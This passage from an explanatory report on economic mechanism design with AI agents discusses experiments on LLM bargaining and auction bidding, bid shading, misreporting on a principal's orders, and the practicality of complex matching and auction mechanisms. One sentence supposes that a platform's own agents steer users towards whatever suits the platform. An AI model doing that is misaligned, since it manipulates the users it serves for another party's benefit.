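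An agent can reveal its principal's limit without stating it. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded about two thirds of its remaining gain each round. It kept 24% of the gains from the deals it made, compared with 47% for o3, and closed the fewest deals. A mechanism that collects sealed reports would protect such an agent, since the other side would see only the outcome.

Training can change these habits. When Bergemann and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models on examples of bargaining, the models' share of the gains roughly doubled, but they closed fewer deals. Further training by trial and error partly reversed both effects.

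It is less clear whether agents honour an outcome they dislike, because no agent in these experiments had the chance to refuse to pay. In the bargaining experiment an accepted offer was final, and in the auction experiments by Zhu and colleagues and by Shah and colleagues, software calculated the payments.

### Private information between principal and agent

In these experiments, the researchers gave each agent its value, so the agent caused any gap between the value and the report. In a real market, an observer sees only the report. If a buyer's agent reports 20, the buyer may value the good at 30 and have an agent that shades its bids, or the buyer may have told an honest agent to report 20.

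Clearer rules or a better model can correct an agent that departs from its instructions, but not one that misreports because its principal told it to. Preventing that kind of misreporting requires payments that make honesty worthwhile for the principal, or outside evidence of the principal's valuation.

Some instructions distort an agent's reports even when nobody tells it to lie. When Zhu and colleagues told their older models to be risk-averse, the average error rose from $3.20 to $4.71, although the best bid doesn't depend on risk aversion. A principal who adds "be careful with my money" to an agent's instructions could accidentally have the same effect.

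An agent's errors can also give an otherwise honest principal a reason to misreport its value to the agent. If the agent bids 88% of the value it is given, as GPT-4o did, a principal whose true value is 40 should claim about 45 so that the agent bids 40. If a new version of the model then bids the full value it is given, the principal's bids will be too high until it notices the change.

The impossibility theorem would still apply if principals traded through honest agents. It covers every bargaining procedure, and the agents and the mechanism together form one, in which the principals choose what to tell their agents.

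Honest mistakes about the principal's value do less harm. In the uniform example with expected-externality payments, an agent that misjudges the value by 0.1 costs its principal 0.005, or 3% of the average gains from trade. An agent that is unsure of the value does best to report its average estimate.

### The practical case for agents

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue that AI agents could make elaborate mechanisms practical. Their main example is deferred acceptance, a matching method that uses each participant's full ranking of the options. Few people would rank thousands of jobs or homes, so most platforms make simple recommendations instead. An agent could build the ranking from a written description of what its principal wants and from past choices, such as a home buyer repeatedly choosing houses near parks.

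The same argument applies to Groves payments for several goods. Ten goods can form 1,023 bundles, and a bidder may have to value every one. An agent could value them all in seconds, and could also calculate expected payments that few people would work out by hand.

Shahidi and colleagues expect the benefit to depend on how complicated users' preferences are. A home seller mostly cares about price and speed, while a buyer may care about dozens of features. Users may be unable to say what they want, and agents may misread what they do say. A platform's own agents may also steer users towards whatever suits the platform.

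Lower costs don't make reports truthful, though. In their chapter, Shahidi and colleagues expect consumers' agents to withhold information to get better prices, and they report no experiment on honesty. Easier calculation doesn't make participation worthwhile either, since an agent can also use it to work out when its principal would do better to stay out. They also expect agents to run many negotiations at once. That would give principals better alternatives, so a mechanism would have to offer them more to keep them in.

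### Which mechanisms the experiments cover

The auction experiments test Groves payments in the simplest case, the sale of one item. They also give indirect evidence about posted prices, because a rising price is a series of questions about whether the good is worth more than the price. The older models answered these well, with losing bidders dropping out within about $1.20 of their value on average and no agent staying in much beyond it. The double auctions described under collusion add evidence about markets with several buyers and sellers.

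None of these experiments used expected-externality payments, contracts signed before values are known, shared ownership, bets on correlated values or Mezzetti's payments after the fact. They also didn't let agents make trade conditional on being able to inspect each other's code.

The auctions also don't test whether agents will choose to participate, a choice the impossibility theorem depends on. A losing bidder pays nothing, and a bidder who reports honestly in a second-price auction with private values can't lose money, so an agent has no reason to stay out. A closer test would give agents values from the uniform example, offer them the expected-externality contract, and record whether buyers with values below 0.41 refuse it.
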